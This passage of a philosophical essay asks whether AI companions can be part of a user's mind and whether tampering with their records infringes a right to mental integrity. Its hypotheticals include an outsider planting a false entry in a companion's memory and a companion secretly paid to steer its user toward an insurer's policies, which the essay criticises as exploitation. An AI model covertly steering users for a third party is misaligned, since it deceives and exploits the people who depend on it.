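Rupert's point about economy is harder to answer. Clark and Chalmers rejected the embedded account of Otto's walk because it takes an extra step. Rupert replies that the step is informative because it explains why a notebook user and a person relying on memory perform differently. He has the stronger argument about which theory psychology should choose.

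### Letting in too much

Rupert's best-known example is directory enquiries. Otto can ring the operator at any time, does so whenever he needs a number, and accepts whatever the operator tells him. The conditions of constancy, access and endorsement therefore imply that he already has a belief about the phone number of every listed person, including people he has never heard of. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. In *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, Hvorecký and Miłkowski report the worry that once we admit some outside processes to the mind, we have no principled place to stop.

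AI companions make the problem much worse, because Ruth would accept whatever her companion told her about the population of Peru or the melting point of lead.

Clark and Chalmers could exclude the phone numbers by requiring past endorsement, since Otto has never approved them. Rupert thinks this undermines their thesis. Endorsement is a conscious act inside the organism, so requiring it gives the organism the special status that the thesis was meant to remove. The notebook then looks like a tool that the real mind uses. Rupert concedes that a defender can accept this special status, because the thesis only requires that some parts of the mind lie outside the organism. That seems enough to answer the objection, since Ruth's conscious judgment can determine which records become hers without being the only thing that is hers.

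A weaker condition would require only that the person caused the record to exist. Rupert rejects this because a single keystroke can create an enormous database. Ruth might connect her email account to the companion with one tap, but that would not make her believe every message in it. Palermos's requirement of continuous two-way feedback would exclude the directory, but also the record of the loan.

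Hvorecký and Miłkowski also object that a mind whose parts come and go with each task has no stable structure for a science to describe. Ruth's companion has been with her for three years and is involved in most of her decisions, so this objection applies less to her than to someone who borrows a calculator. Their question about where an extension stops is more troubling. They ask whether learning a poem extends the mind with the poem's words, the whole vocabulary, or the rules of grammar.

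The same question arises about Ruth's companion. If the model she shares with other users is part of her mind, it is also part of every other devoted user's mind, and one routine repair alters all their minds. Requiring past endorsement avoids this result, but it protects only the records Ruth has approved. Defenders of the extension premise therefore have a second reason not to count the companion's advice as part of her mind.

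### Are the entries beliefs?

A person's beliefs affect one another. If Inga hears that the museum has moved to Queens, she will stop expecting to pass it on 53rd Street and will rethink where to have lunch. If Otto writes the new address in his notebook, an older plan to meet a friend "opposite the museum, on 53rd Street" can remain on another page, and nothing in the notebook will correct it. According to this objection, a record that doesn't adjust to the rest of what a person thinks is not a belief.

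Companions do somewhat better than notebooks, since some, like Sentient, resolve contradictions in their own records. But this doesn't connect the records with what is in the user's head. During the five hours before Ruth reads the false entry, her warmth towards Daniel and her confidence that he keeps his word don't change. Someone who had just come to believe that her brother had never repaid £4,000 would probably feel differently about him. Defenders can rightly reply that perfect integration is too much to ask, since people often hold conflicting beliefs for years without noticing. But the unread entry has no effect on anything in Ruth's head.

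Palermos gives a better answer in his book *Cyborg Rights* (2025). According to Capriati's *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* (2026), Palermos is willing to concede that Otto's notes are not beliefs. He argues that Otto's mind extends anyway, because the whole process by which Otto stores and retrieves information runs through the notebook, which makes the notebook part of his remembering.

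Capriati remains unconvinced that minds extend. Capriati argues that data on a phone can move from one device to another because someone has already put them into words or pictures, whereas thoughts may never fit fully into any language. This difference doesn't cleanly separate data from thoughts, since Inga's memory of a street address fits fully into words and is still a memory.

If Palermos is right, it no longer follows from the unread entry that Ruth believed for five hours that Daniel owed her money. The outsider may still have altered part of the system she remembers with, much as a surgeon could alter a region of her brain without giving her any particular false belief. An opponent can reply that Ruth was not remembering anything that night, so there was no process to interfere with. Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa suggests an answer. Whether someone holds a belief they are not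 thinking about depends partly on what would happen if they needed it, and the outsider changed what would have happened if Ruth had woken and asked.

### A companion that answers back

Clark later restated the endorsement condition to say that a person should not usually subject the information to critical scrutiny, "unlike the opinions of other people". Otto doesn't argue with his notebook, but Ruth's companion speaks to her and gives reasons, and she can ask it to defend what it has said. Her trust in it may be more like trust in a speaker than like reliance on memory, and we normally think a speaker, however trusted, has a mind separate from the listener's.

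Clark and Chalmers do not think this rules out extension, and they see no reason in principle why one person's mind could not be partly made up of another's. In an unusually interdependent couple, each partner's beliefs might play the role for the other that the notebook plays for Otto. A waiter might hold a regular customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, and a secretary or an accountant might do something similar. Clark and Chalmers cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who was bad at remembering names and relied on his wife Nell to remember them. More tentatively, they allow that a patient who always defers to a doctor might hold some beliefs about an illness through the doctor. On their view, extension depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, so the ability to speak doesn't disqualify the companion.

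Their examples raise a problem for the integrity premise, though. Suppose Ruth relied on a human adviser. If the adviser read a book and changed her views on insurance, nobody would think she needed Ruth's consent, or that she had infringed Ruth's right to mental integrity by not asking. If an insurer secretly paid the adviser to recommend its policies, we would call it bribery and a breach of trust. So either the adviser is not part of Ruth's mind, or someone can alter part of a person's mind without consent and without infringing that person's rights.

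Defenders can reply that the adviser has a mind of her own and a right to change it, which would defeat any claim Ruth had on her. A company that rewrites a companion's instructions can't appeal to such a right. This explains why the adviser may change her views freely, but not why we find "bribery" a complete description of the insurer's payment. That description fits the paid steering case just as well. The record of the loan is different. When the companion looks it up for Ruth, it does what Nell Wooden did with names for her husband, and an outsider who secretly fed Nell false names would come closer to interfering with his memory.

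Gallagher (2013) defends a looser account of how minds extend through people, one that also covers social institutions. Ongaro, Hardman and Deschenaux (2022), in *Why the extended mind is nothing special but is central*, object that such accounts still begin from one person's private aims. They argue that minds extend to other people mainly when people act together. In an example they borrow, strangers in a park run to a shelter when it rains, while dancers in an outdoor ballet make the same movements as part of a performance. Only the dancers act as a group, and they can do so because they trust one another to share the group's aims. A goal is collective in this sense only if achieving it for one member achieves it for all.

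Once the insurer has paid the company, Ruth and her companion no longer share an aim by the standard of Ongaro and colleagues, though they might still seem to be pursuing her goals together. The company gets what it wants whenever she buys that insurer's policy, whether or not another would have suited her better.

### Parts and parasites

Rachael Brown, a philosopher, and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist, base a separate objection on this difference in aims. In the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, they ask whether smartphones are parts of our minds or parasites. A parasite benefits from a close relationship that harms its host. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, they say that a phone's activity partly reflects "the goals and desires of the companies that produced it". In a popular article reprinted by ZME Science, they argue that phones were useful at first but that the relationship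 has since become parasitic, as sometimes happens between species.

The article compares this with the cleaner wrasse, a small fish that eats parasites and dead skin off larger fish. Sometimes a wrasse cheats and bites healthy flesh, and the larger fish chases it away or stops coming back. This policing keeps the arrangement good for both, but it only works if the larger fish notices the bite and can respond. In *Smartphones*, a statement from the Australian National University, Brown says that exploitation by phones is often hidden and that people have already handed over tasks such as memory and navigation. Brown and Brooks conclude in *The six-legged smart phone* that individual choice can't reliably restore the balance and that legal limits are needed.

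The comparison fits the paid steering case well. Ruth can't see the bite, and after three years she would find it hard to leave. If a part of someone's mind has to serve that person, a companion that secretly works for an insurer is not part of Ruth's.

But something harmful can still be part of a person. A diseased appendix is part of the patient until a surgeon removes it, and a belief acquired through propaganda is still the person's own, even though it serves the propagandist. Autonomy's *The ethics of extension* treats outside control as a reason for more concern about extended minds, and discusses what it means to pay monthly rent for access to part of one's own mind. Brown and Brooks also describe phones as parasites only some of the time. If a companion had to serve Ruth to be part of her mind, one that gave her good advice on Monday and steered her towards the insurer on Tuesday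 would have left her mind overnight without her noticing.

The parasite objection therefore doesn't show that companions lie outside the mind. It does offer a different account, on which paid steering is wrong because a company exploits someone who depends on it and can't detect the exploitation. That account applies equally to tools that were never part of anyone's mind.

### Could an experiment decide?

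Rupert saw that arguments from intuition were heading for a stalemate and hoped that scientists could break it by adopting the extended view and seeing whether it led to a flourishing research programme. Others have since argued that no result could favour either side. Hvorecký and Miłkowski use the example of bowlers, who smile more when they turn to their friends than when they hit the pins. On the embedded view, the friends affect the bowler's emotion from outside, and on the extended view they are part of it. Both views describe the same causes and predict the same smiles, so they seem to differ only in where they draw the mind's boundary.

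Hvorecký and Miłkowski themselves resist the conclusion that the dispute is only about words. Theories that fit the evidence equally well can still differ in simplicity and scope, and Hvorecký and Miłkowski think the extended view probably does worse on both because of cognitive bloat. This is a reason to prefer the embedded view as a framework for research, but it is hard to see why a framework's convenience for research should settle whether somebody wronged Ruth. Ongaro and colleagues agree that no finding could settle what counts as mental, and doubt that science needs it settled. Biologists, for example, study viruses without an exact definition of life.

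Suppose a researcher asked Ruth, while the false entry was in place, whether Daniel had repaid her. She would say no if she had her phone, and otherwise that she didn't know. A brain scan would show nothing unusual. The extended and embedded views both predict all of this but disagree about whether part of her mind had changed.

A right can depend on a boundary that measurement cannot settle. Doctors can establish that a patient's brain has stopped working, but no instrument can show that this counts as death, so legislators and courts have had to decide. They could also decide whether a companion is part of its user's mind, and there may be moral reasons for drawing the line in one place rather than another. But expert testimony could not prove the extension premise to a sceptic, because the company or the outsider could accept all the facts and still adopt the embedded view.

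These objections matter more in some cases than in others. In the planted entry case, both sides agree that Ruth ended up with a false belief. In the unread entry case, any claim that the outsider altered her mind depends entirely on the extended view.

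## What the right to mental integrity protects

Whether the outsider infringed Ruth's right to mental integrity in the planted entry case depends on which interferences the right covers, and its defenders disagree about that. The false belief she acquires doesn't settle the question, because people pick up false beliefs from one another all the time, through gossip, bad jokes and honest mistakes, and nobody thinks that every one of these infringes a right.

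### Lucien's mood

Most people accept a right against interference with the body, which helps to explain why a surgeon needs a patient's consent. A similar right for the mind is more controversial. In *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas defends one with a series of stories about a gloomy man called Lucien. He changes the story step by step to rule out other explanations of what is wrong in it, and infers the right from the wrong that remains rather than from a deeper principle.

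In the first story, Lucien refuses to see a counsellor. While he sleeps, his housemate puts electrodes on his head and passes a small current through the mood centres of his brain. This cheers him up for a week and, as the housemate knew it would, has no other effects. Douglas thinks the housemate wronged Lucien, and most readers will probably agree. Lucien's lack of a chance to refuse does not by itself explain the wrong, because someone who compliments a stranger on his outfit also changes his mental state without giving him a chance to refuse, and does nothing wrong. A right to refuse must therefore rest on some other right.

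Douglas thinks the housemate wrongs Lucien, if only mildly, even in versions of the case that rule out three possible explanations of the wrong. The first explanation is that the housemate reduced Lucien's control over his mood, so Douglas supposes that a brain tumour was causing the gloom and Lucien had no control over it anyway. The second is that Lucien's moods should not be the product of other people's interference, so Douglas supposes that a barista had been putting a gloom-inducing drug in Lucien's coffee and his mood was already someone else's doing. The third is that the housemate interfered with Lucien's reasoning or goals, so Douglas confines the gloom to drug-induced dreams of clouds crossing the sky, in which Lucien does no reasoning and which he never remembers.

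The current also altered Lucien's brain, which is part of his body. Douglas therefore imagines a current that changes the brain about as much but doesn't affect Lucien's mental life. Using it seems a lesser wrong, or a different kind of wrong. He concludes that a right over the body can't fully explain the wrong done to Lucien, and that Lucien also has a right against interference with his mind.

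The argument is weakest in the dream version, where so little of the original wrong remains that a reader might call the housemate merely presumptuous. It is also hard to have firm intuitions about brain changes with no mental effects. But the first story still needs some explanation, and Douglas points out that other defenders of a moral right to mental integrity have rarely argued for it in full.

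### Control over one's own mind

Some definitions start from the idea that a person's mind is theirs to control. In 2014 the legal scholars Bublitz and Merkel proposed a right to mental self-determination. According to Ligthart (2025), in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*, its main premise is that everyone has a right to control their own state of mind. Other people must therefore refrain from severe interference that works by "undermining mental control or exploiting pre-existing mental weaknesses". Bublitz and Merkel's examples, as listed by Tesink and colleagues, include subliminal images, drinks spiked with drugs that act on the brain, and magnetic stimulation of the brain without consent.

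Bublitz and Merkel appeal to self-ownership. They argue that anyone who thinks people own their bodies has a compelling reason to think people also own their minds, which are even more central to who they are. They also think that protecting the brain is not enough, because brainwashing is wrong due to its effect on the mind, not any damage to tissue.

Lavazza (2018) defines mental integrity more broadly, as "the individual's mastery of his mental states and his brain data". Under the corresponding right, as quoted in Cassinadri's *The Right to Mental Integrity* (2025), "no one can read, spread, or alter such states and data" without consent in order to condition the person in any way. Lavazza was writing about brain implants, and feared that they could deprive people of full control over their thoughts.

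Zohny, Lyreskog and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery of Mental Integrity*, object that nobody has full control over their thoughts. Most thoughts come to us without our choosing them, and a person would have to know a thought's content before having it to choose it in advance. People also can't simply decide to believe that the world is flat.

They find it more plausible that control means freedom from other people's interference. A factory owner may be unable to determine how each item turns out, but she still loses something important if outsiders start choosing her raw materials. The difficulty is then deciding what counts as interference, because books, conversations and upbringing all shape what people think, and a mind free of such influence would be neither possible nor desirable.

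### From direct interference to bypassing reason

Ienca and Andorno's definition of 2017 is much narrower. On their account, an action threatens mental integrity only if it meets three conditions:

1. It involves "direct access to and manipulation of neural signalling".
2. It is unauthorised, meaning that the person whose signals they are has not given informed consent.
3. It results in physical or psychological harm.

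They were responding to devices that can read and alter brain activity, and they base the right on avoiding harm. Their examples include malicious hacking of these devices.

Bublitz and Merkel had already distinguished direct from indirect interventions. An indirect intervention, such as conversation, reaches a person through the senses and then passes through psychological processes. A direct one, such as a drug or an electric current, reaches the brain by another route. The distinction seemed to matter because people have more control over what they perceive than over direct interventions. Someone who hears a claim can question it or look for evidence against it, which they can't do with a drug or a current.

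Zohny and colleagues find two faults in this. One is that "direct" is hard to define. If it requires an electrode to touch the neurons, then magnetic stimulation through the skull is not direct, and neither are many of the devices that prompted the debate.

The other is that a signal can bypass the senses and still leave a person free to judge it. They describe an experiment in which three people played a game like Tetris. Two senders told a receiver whether to turn a falling block, using a device that stimulated the receiver's brain to produce a flash of light. The senders sometimes gave false signals on purpose, so the receiver had to decide whether to believe them.

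Zohny and colleagues also compare three ways of bringing someone to think that the Earth is flat. A speaker could argue for it aloud. A device could stimulate the person's auditory cortex so that they heard the same argument. Or a device could alter the person's brain so that they believed it without ever considering the idea. Only the third takes away the chance to assess the belief. In their view, directness therefore matters only as a rough sign that an intervention avoids rational assessment.

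Douglas uses the term "bypassing influence" for an influence that does not work by engaging a person's autonomous or rational thought. Some bypassing influences come through the senses. In another version of the dream story, the housemate plays a buzzing sound while Lucien sleeps. It resembles the buzz of a lamp that was in the room when Lucien once received good news, and the association lifts his mood. Douglas thinks it plausible that the housemate interferes with Lucien's mind even though the sound enters through his ears.

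In his 2026 book *Protecting Minds*, Douglas develops this into a right against some actions that alter mental states through processes that do not respond to reasons for or against the change. Among these actions he includes brain interventions without consent, subliminal images, and the loot boxes (random prizes) in some computer games. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) describes a closely related right to form attitudes in light of reasons.

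Zohny and colleagues accept the bypassing test but think it needs a further condition. They argue that if every loss of rational control damaged mental integrity, the term would just be another name for a loss of autonomy. Because "integrity" suggests wholeness, they think an intervention damages mental integrity only if it bypasses a person's reasoning in a way that reliably leads to alienation, the experience of being separated from one's own mental states. Some patients have reported this with deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease that uses implanted electrodes.

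This condition leaves out the most skilful manipulation. Finding a new desire alien at least warns a person that something has happened to them. If the desire feels like their own, they are not alienated, although the interference may have gone deeper.

Cassinadri adds a requirement of harm instead of alienation. On his definition, the right protects against significant bypassing influences, direct or indirect, that occur without the person's informed consent and cause mental harm. The harm can be phenomenological, such as pain or distress, or functional, meaning that the person loses a mental capacity or can no longer use it properly. He wants to distinguish mental integrity from mere control over one's mind, and thinks alienation is only one of the harms that matter.

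An influence probably doesn't have to be harmful to violate mental integrity, since Lucien's housemate did him good and still seems to have wronged him. Harmful influences on the mind aren't always wrong either. Zohny and colleagues point out that hearing from a loved one that you are a disappointment may be devastating, but you have no right to be protected from hearing it.

### Perfume and the threshold of significance

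The bypassing test has its own problem, which is that it covers too many ordinary influences. A woman who wears perfume on a date may stir feelings of attraction without giving her companion any reason for them. If every bypassing influence counted, she would infringe his right to mental integrity, as would anyone who played soft music at a dinner party. Ligthart, Ienca and colleagues (2023) warn in *Minding Rights* that the right "threatens to be very expansive" because people constantly influence one another's beliefs, desires and feelings. If everyone infringed the right several times a day, people would stop taking complaints about it seriously.

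Cassinadri contrasts ordinary perfume with one that a chemist designs to make everyone fall in love with him. Both bypass reason, so the difference must be the size of the effect. Rights over the body work the same way. Douglas observes that turning on a light sends photons into other people's eyes, and that waving a hand near someone's arm can make the hairs quiver. Neither clearly infringes a right, because the interference is trivial.

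Douglas therefore proposes a threshold of significance. According to Cassinadri, whether an interference is significant depends on how many mental states or parts of the mind it affects, how central or important they are, and how large and lasting the change is. Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel object that this threshold is unclear, or at least hard to apply. Cassinadri accepts the objection and leaves the problem open.

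These factors have no common scale, so we can't use the threshold to decide whether a violent change of mood that lasts an hour matters more than a slight one that lasts for years. "Important" is also ambiguous. Douglas (2026), in *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"*, a short article about his book, suggests that a mental state can be important because many others depend on it, as with a belief that the scientific method is reliable, or because the person identifies with it, as with an attachment to a friend who died long ago. He is unsure whether knock-on effects change how seriously someone has wronged you. For example, someone might slip a mood-lifting drug into your coffee and, partly because you feel better, you develop a passion for model trains.

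The same uncertainty applies to Ruth's case. The outsider altered one record, of a loan she had not thought about for two years. Judged by that alone, the change is small. But it has already led Ruth to turn Daniel down, and it may make her trust him less in general. If these effects count, the interference was serious. It may also be lasting, since Ruth will hold the false belief until something exposes it.

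The threshold's vagueness alone is not a good reason to give it up. The right over the body also has unclear edges, yet people know that a punch infringes it and a brush of sleeves on a crowded train does not. But this vagueness does mean that the threshold gives little guidance about small edits to a companion's memory, which may be the most common kind of tampering.

Cassinadri mentions another option, which is to treat every bypassing influence as significant but permit those that express a protected personal interest, as wearing perfume does. On this approach, wearing perfume on a date interferes with the other person's mind, but permissibly.

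### Infringement, violation and consent

For Douglas, having a right against some treatment means that other people owe you a *pro tanto* duty not to treat you that way. Such a duty has weight, but other considerations can outweigh it. Someone who breaks the duty infringes the right, and also violates it if nothing outweighs the duty. Suppose that a friend plants the false entry because she knows that Daniel will gamble away whatever Ruth gives him. If the right covers planting the entry, she infringes it, and she probably also violates it, since she could have told Ruth about the gambling instead.

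Not all writers on mental integrity reserve "violation" for unjustified infringements. Cassinadri, for example, discusses whether forced brain stimulation of sex offenders could be a "legitimate violation" of their cognitive liberty, where others would say "justified infringement".

Ligthart uses the distinction to argue that a significant mental interference is enough to infringe the right, while directness and harm help to determine whether the infringement could be justified. This fits Lucien's case better than a definition that requires harm. The housemate can defend what he did by pointing out that the current did Lucien good, but that doesn't show that Lucien had no complaint. The distinction also explains why the argument about tampering appeals to mental integrity rather than freedom of thought, which lawyers usually treat as absolute. *Enslaving Minds* notes that manipulation is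 generally a *pro tanto* wrong that is sometimes justified, and so fits poorly under a right that allows no exceptions.

A person can waive a right by consenting, and then there is no infringement to justify. For example, a patient may agree in advance that doctors can restrain and sedate her if she becomes delirious.

Zohny and colleagues object to including a lack of consent in the definition of mental integrity. A patient may agree to deep brain stimulation, gain the freedom to pursue what she values most, and still feel alienated from some of her mental states. But a patient who consents can lose some of her mental integrity without being wronged. Cassinadri describes such a patient as giving up a negotiable part of it. If nobody had warned her of the risk, the treatment would have violated her right. He also suggests, tentatively, that people cannot sign away the basic capacity to control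 their own minds.

The outsider planted the entry without Ruth's consent, so this dispute doesn't affect her case. The dispute matters more for companies, which may claim that users waived the right by accepting the terms of service. On Cassinadri's account, a waiver requires properly informed consent, which few people give by clicking "accept".

### Three neighbouring rights

Mental integrity overlaps with cognitive liberty, mental privacy and psychological continuity, and some authors merge them. In the minimal definitions offered by Ligthart and colleagues, mental integrity protects against certain forms of interference with the mind, mental privacy protects against certain forms of access to it, and cognitive liberty protects mental self-determination. Ienca and Andorno proposed a further right to psychological continuity, which protects personality and identity from changes that other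 people make without consent.

Cognitive liberty includes the freedom to change one's own mind by whatever means one chooses. If a government banned a harmless device that adults used to lift their mood, it would breach only cognitive liberty, because it would not read or alter anyone's mind.

Cassinadri illustrates a violation of mental privacy with a hacker who breaks into a server that holds people's brain data and does nothing further with it. The people may never find out, and their minds work as before. His example of a violation of mental integrity is a "blind" attack, in which a hacker who knows nothing about a patient's condition damages their brain by overstimulating it through an implant. This harms the patient without invading their privacy, and it need not change their personality.

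A breach of psychological continuity that leaves mental integrity intact is harder to find. Suppose someone secretly uses a device to make a shy man outgoing, and he suffers no distress and loses no ability. If a breach of mental integrity requires distress or lost ability, the device has changed his personality without breaching his mental integrity. Cassinadri would probably reject this example, since he treats continuity as a special case of mental integrity and counts unwanted personality changes among the harms.

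He also holds that every breach of the other rights breaches cognitive liberty, because it takes away some of a person's control over their own mind. On his account, the hackers therefore breach cognitive liberty too. Only cognitive liberty can be breached without breaching any of the other rights, as when a manipulator secretly makes Lucien's dream less gloomy and does him no harm.

The outsider who planted the false entry also got into Ruth's account and presumably read the record of the loan. Mental privacy, as Cassinadri describes it, covers any data from which others can work out what someone thinks, so the outsider breached Ruth's mental privacy even if the companion is not part of her mind. But an outsider who read the same record and changed nothing would have invaded her privacy just as much, and Daniel might have got his deposit, so the breach of privacy does not explain the worst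 part of the case.

### The planted entry under five definitions

The table below follows the exact wording of each definition. Its entries also depend on the assumptions that the outsider wanted to influence Ruth and that, if the extended mind thesis is true, the loan record is part of her mind.

| Definition | Is the planted entry a breach? | Why | Does the answer depend on the extended mind thesis? |
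|---|---|---|---|
| Bublitz and Merkel: severe interference with mental self-determination | Probably, if the record is part of Ruth's mind; otherwise doubtful | If it is, the outsider changed her belief with no chance for her to resist, though the change must also be severe. If not, she received a false message that she could have questioned. | Yes |
| Ienca and Andorno: unauthorised, harmful manipulation of neural signalling | No | The outsider changed data on a server and did not touch her neural signalling. | No |
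| Lavazza: altering mental states without consent in order to condition the person | Yes | The outsider changed what she believes about Daniel, without her consent, in order to influence her. | No, but on the extended view the breach happens when the outsider edits the record, and on the embedded view when Ruth hears the answer. |
| Zohny and colleagues: bypassing reason in a way that reliably leads to alienation | No | The false belief feels like any other belief of hers. | No |
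| Cassinadri: a significant bypassing influence, without informed consent, that produces mental harm | Probably, if the record is part of her mind and self; otherwise doubtful | If it is, the edit bypassed her reasoning and damaged her ability to recall her dealings with Daniel. If not, she reasoned normally from false information. | Yes |

The two "no" answers in the table do little to show that the outsider did nothing wrong. Ienca and Andorno, like Zohny and colleagues, were writing about devices that act on the brain, and the outsider may have wronged Ruth in some other way. A defender of the extended mind could also argue that the word "neural" in Ienca and Andorno's definition is arbitrary. By the parity principle, if a record on a server functions as a memory, it shouldn't matter that it isn't made of neurons. But this is a reason to rewrite the definition, and the new version would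 depend on the extended mind thesis.

Lavazza's "yes" is not very informative either. A neighbour who falsely told Ruth that Daniel had never repaid her, hoping to turn her against him, would also have altered her mental states without consent in order to influence her. This would be wrong, but if every malicious lie breaches mental integrity, the right adds little to the ordinary rule against lying.

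The two definitions that depend on the extended mind thesis are more informative. On the embedded view, the outsider did something like forging a bank statement and leaving it on Ruth's desk. She took in false information through her senses and drew a sensible conclusion from it. Douglas puts deception in a grey area, where it is intuitively unclear whether someone has interfered with a mind or only influenced it.

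Ruth has a good reason to trust the companion, since it has given her good answers for three years, and she would presumably change her mind if her bank showed her Daniel's payments. So the fact that she accepts whatever it tells her doesn't show that her reasoning played no part.

If the record is one of Ruth's beliefs, the case is no longer in the grey area. The outsider changed her belief by changing stored data, without going through her reasoning. This meets even Douglas's narrow condition for clear cases of mental interference, that someone alters another person's mental states by purely physical means. So if the extended mind thesis is right, the tampering is less like a deception and much closer to what the housemate did to Lucien.

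Cassinadri is slightly stricter, extending the right, in two layers of protection, only to devices that are part of a person's self as well as their mind. It would therefore matter whether Ruth regards the companion as part of who she is.

Even so, the extended mind thesis does not guarantee that the right covers the record. Douglas considers the objection that, if minds extend, tearing a page out of someone's diary would infringe the right just as altering their brain would, which many people find hard to believe. He prefers to accept this consequence, but suggests that readers who can't could limit the right to the parts of the mind that lie inside the person. He argues that moral protection need not have the same boundary as the mind.

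This preserves the right but makes the integrity premise false, because altering part of a person's mind without consent would no longer always infringe the right. A critic could then accept that Ruth's record of the loan is one of her beliefs and still ask why it should have the same protection as her brain.

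## Is altering a device as serious as altering a brain?

Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings can matter morally as much as interfering with the person, but they gave no argument for this. The suggestion needs one, because knowing what a mind consists of does not settle how people should treat its parts.

The argument about tampering can succeed even if altering a device is less serious than altering a brain. Deliberately stepping on a stranger's foot and breaking the stranger's leg both infringe a right over the body, although breaking the leg is far worse. Similarly, changing Ruth's record could infringe her right to mental integrity even if changing her brain would be much more serious. A difference between devices and brains defeats the integrity premise only if it means the right doesn't cover devices at all.

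### Levy's two principles

The philosopher Neil Levy, in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, argued that if minds extend beyond the skull, an intervention in the brain can't be especially troubling just because it is internal. In his 2007 book *Neuroethics* he turned this into the ethical parity principle, which has a strong and a weak version. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, quotes both:

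- **Strong parity:** because the mind extends into the environment, altering the outside props that people think with is, other things being equal, "ethically on a par with alterations of the brain".
- **Weak parity:** altering outside props is on a par with altering the brain, other things being equal, exactly as far as our reasons for objecting to changes in the brain also apply to changes in the environment.

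Strong parity depends on the extended mind thesis, but weak parity does not. Levy accepts the strong version but mostly relies on the weak one in the book.

Heinrichs points out that the argument for strong parity is missing a premise. Even if Otto's notebook is part of his mind, it deserves the same protection as his brain only if everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has equal moral value. But parts of the same thing often differ in importance, which is why we protect a retina more carefully than a toenail.

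Weak parity doesn't need this premise because it compares the reasons directly. Suppose a surgeon secretly altered Ruth's brain so that she seemed to remember that Daniel never repaid her. The surgeon would have given her a false belief about her brother without her permission or a chance to question it, and would also have cut into her skull and exposed her to infection. The outsider in the planted entry case did all of this except the surgery, although Ruth could have checked her companion's answer against her bank statements. By weak parity, then, whether or not the companion is part of her mind, the outsider's act is nearly as bad as the surgeon's in its effect on her mind, and much less bad overall.

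Parity can also make us less worried about changing brains instead of more worried about changing devices. Levy used it to question the belief that psychiatric drugs and brain stimulation differ fundamentally from older ways of changing people's minds, such as talking therapy. Someone who thinks that changing a line in a notebook is trivial could conclude from parity that changing a memory in the brain is fairly trivial too. As Heinrichs says, parity implies that location doesn't matter in itself, but it gives no reason to object to any particular change. Anyone who thinks the outsider did something grave needs another reason, which they might find, for example, in the story of Lucien and his housemate.

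In a later seminar, Levy defended parity against Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between direct and indirect interventions, arguing that only the effect on the person matters morally, not the means of changing their mind.

Levy's position is a problem for the argument about tampering. It makes the outsider's edit no more serious than a neighbour's lie that left Ruth with the same false belief, so calling the edit an intrusion on her mind doesn't make it any worse. A defender of the argument therefore has to say that bypassing a person's reasoning matters, even though it makes no difference whether the change happens inside their head. That view is consistent but narrower than Levy's.

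### Damaged laptops and a torn page

In *Overcoming Deadlock*, Vold (2018) argues that if strong parity is right, stealing Otto's notebook is more like kicking him in the head than like stealing his gym bag, because the notebook holds his memories and beliefs.

Carter and Palermos base their argument about personal assault partly on a statement in English law that the body includes the organs, the nervous system and the brain, and that bodily injury may include injury to the parts "responsible for his mental and other faculties". The statement names some organs and describes what they do. If the function is what matters, a device that performs it might also count as part of the body.

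Carter and Palermos give the real example of Neil Harbisson, a British artist who was born able to see only in black, white and grey. He hears colours through a device, fixed into his skull, that converts them into sound. The UK passport agency eventually let him wear it in his photograph. In 2012 police officers who thought he was filming them at a demonstration tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos ask what we should say if the police had damaged only the device, so that it scrambled the colours he heard. They think calling this property damage would show a prejudice in favour of biological materials.

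Most people would probably agree that the police had done something worse than break a gadget. But the device is anchored in Harbisson's skull, so the example doesn't show whether damaging it is worse because it is part of his mind or because it is attached to his body.

The other example avoids this problem. A hacker plants malware in an application, and it wrecks the laptops of two people who install it. One person's laptop is new. The other has had his for two years and has rearranged its folders, shortcuts and settings until he can work on it fluently. Carter and Palermos argue that the hacker assaulted only the second owner, because only his laptop had become part of his thinking.

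The second owner has clearly suffered more, but there is a simpler explanation. A vandal who digs up a garden someone has tended for twenty years does more harm than one who digs up a bare plot, and we can explain why without claiming that the garden was part of the gardener's mind. Ruth's three years with her companion likewise show that tampering could harm her greatly, but this is also true on the embedded view, so it doesn't show that the companion is part of her mind.

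Carter and Palermos claim only that extended assault deserves serious consideration. Their argument also does not fully fit the case of the planted entry, because the loan record does not meet their requirement of continuous two-way feedback.

Tesink and colleagues address mental integrity directly, with an example in which Otto mentions that he wants to visit the museum and someone then tears the page with its address out of his notebook. They think nobody should dispute that intentionally altering a person's mental states by physically altering the physical basis of those states is a kind of interference. For Inga, that basis is in her brain. If the extended mind thesis is true, Otto's includes the page. So anyone who thinks that rearranging Inga's memories would infringe her right must think the same about tearing out Otto's page, as long as the intentions are the same and the notebook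 is part of his mind.

Tesink and colleagues assume the extended mind thesis without defending it. They set aside objections to ethical parity because they think critics generally base these on doubts about the thesis. That seems too quick, since someone could accept that the page in Otto's notebook is part of his mind and still think it deserves less protection than his brain because he can write it out again.

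Tesink and colleagues accept that their conclusion extends beyond vandalism to imprisonment. Prison separates an offender from his phone and familiar surroundings. If some of these were parts of his mind, imprisonment could infringe his right to mental integrity even if he suffered no further mental effects. Tesink and colleagues reason similarly about a patient who had to give up a brain implant.

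The prison example is less damaging to the extended view than it may seem, because an infringement can be justified and most people already think imprisonment needs a strong justification. A teacher who takes away a pupil's phone for an hour is a harder case for the view. If the phone is part of the pupil's mind, the teacher has removed part of it, yet hardly anyone thinks the teacher needs the kind of justification a surgeon would need. Douglas's threshold of significance could excuse the teacher, since the pupil gets everything back unchanged. But people who hold the extended view would then have to rely on that vague threshold many times a day.

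### Replacement and backups

Otto can replace his notebook but not his brain. According to Tesink and colleagues, DeMarco and Ford use this difference to argue against Levy's principle.

Carter and Palermos reply that artificial limbs may one day work as well as natural ones. If being replaceable made a part of a person mere property, destroying someone's arm would no longer be assault once that happened. They take backups more seriously, and concede that a new laptop can work just as the old one did within hours. But a backup only moves what needs protecting from the machine to the online account and the stored copy, where Ruth's companion already is.

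Heinrichs uses replaceability to rank outside aids:

- A *mere tool* does something that the person could do unaided, as when someone uses paper to add up a short list.
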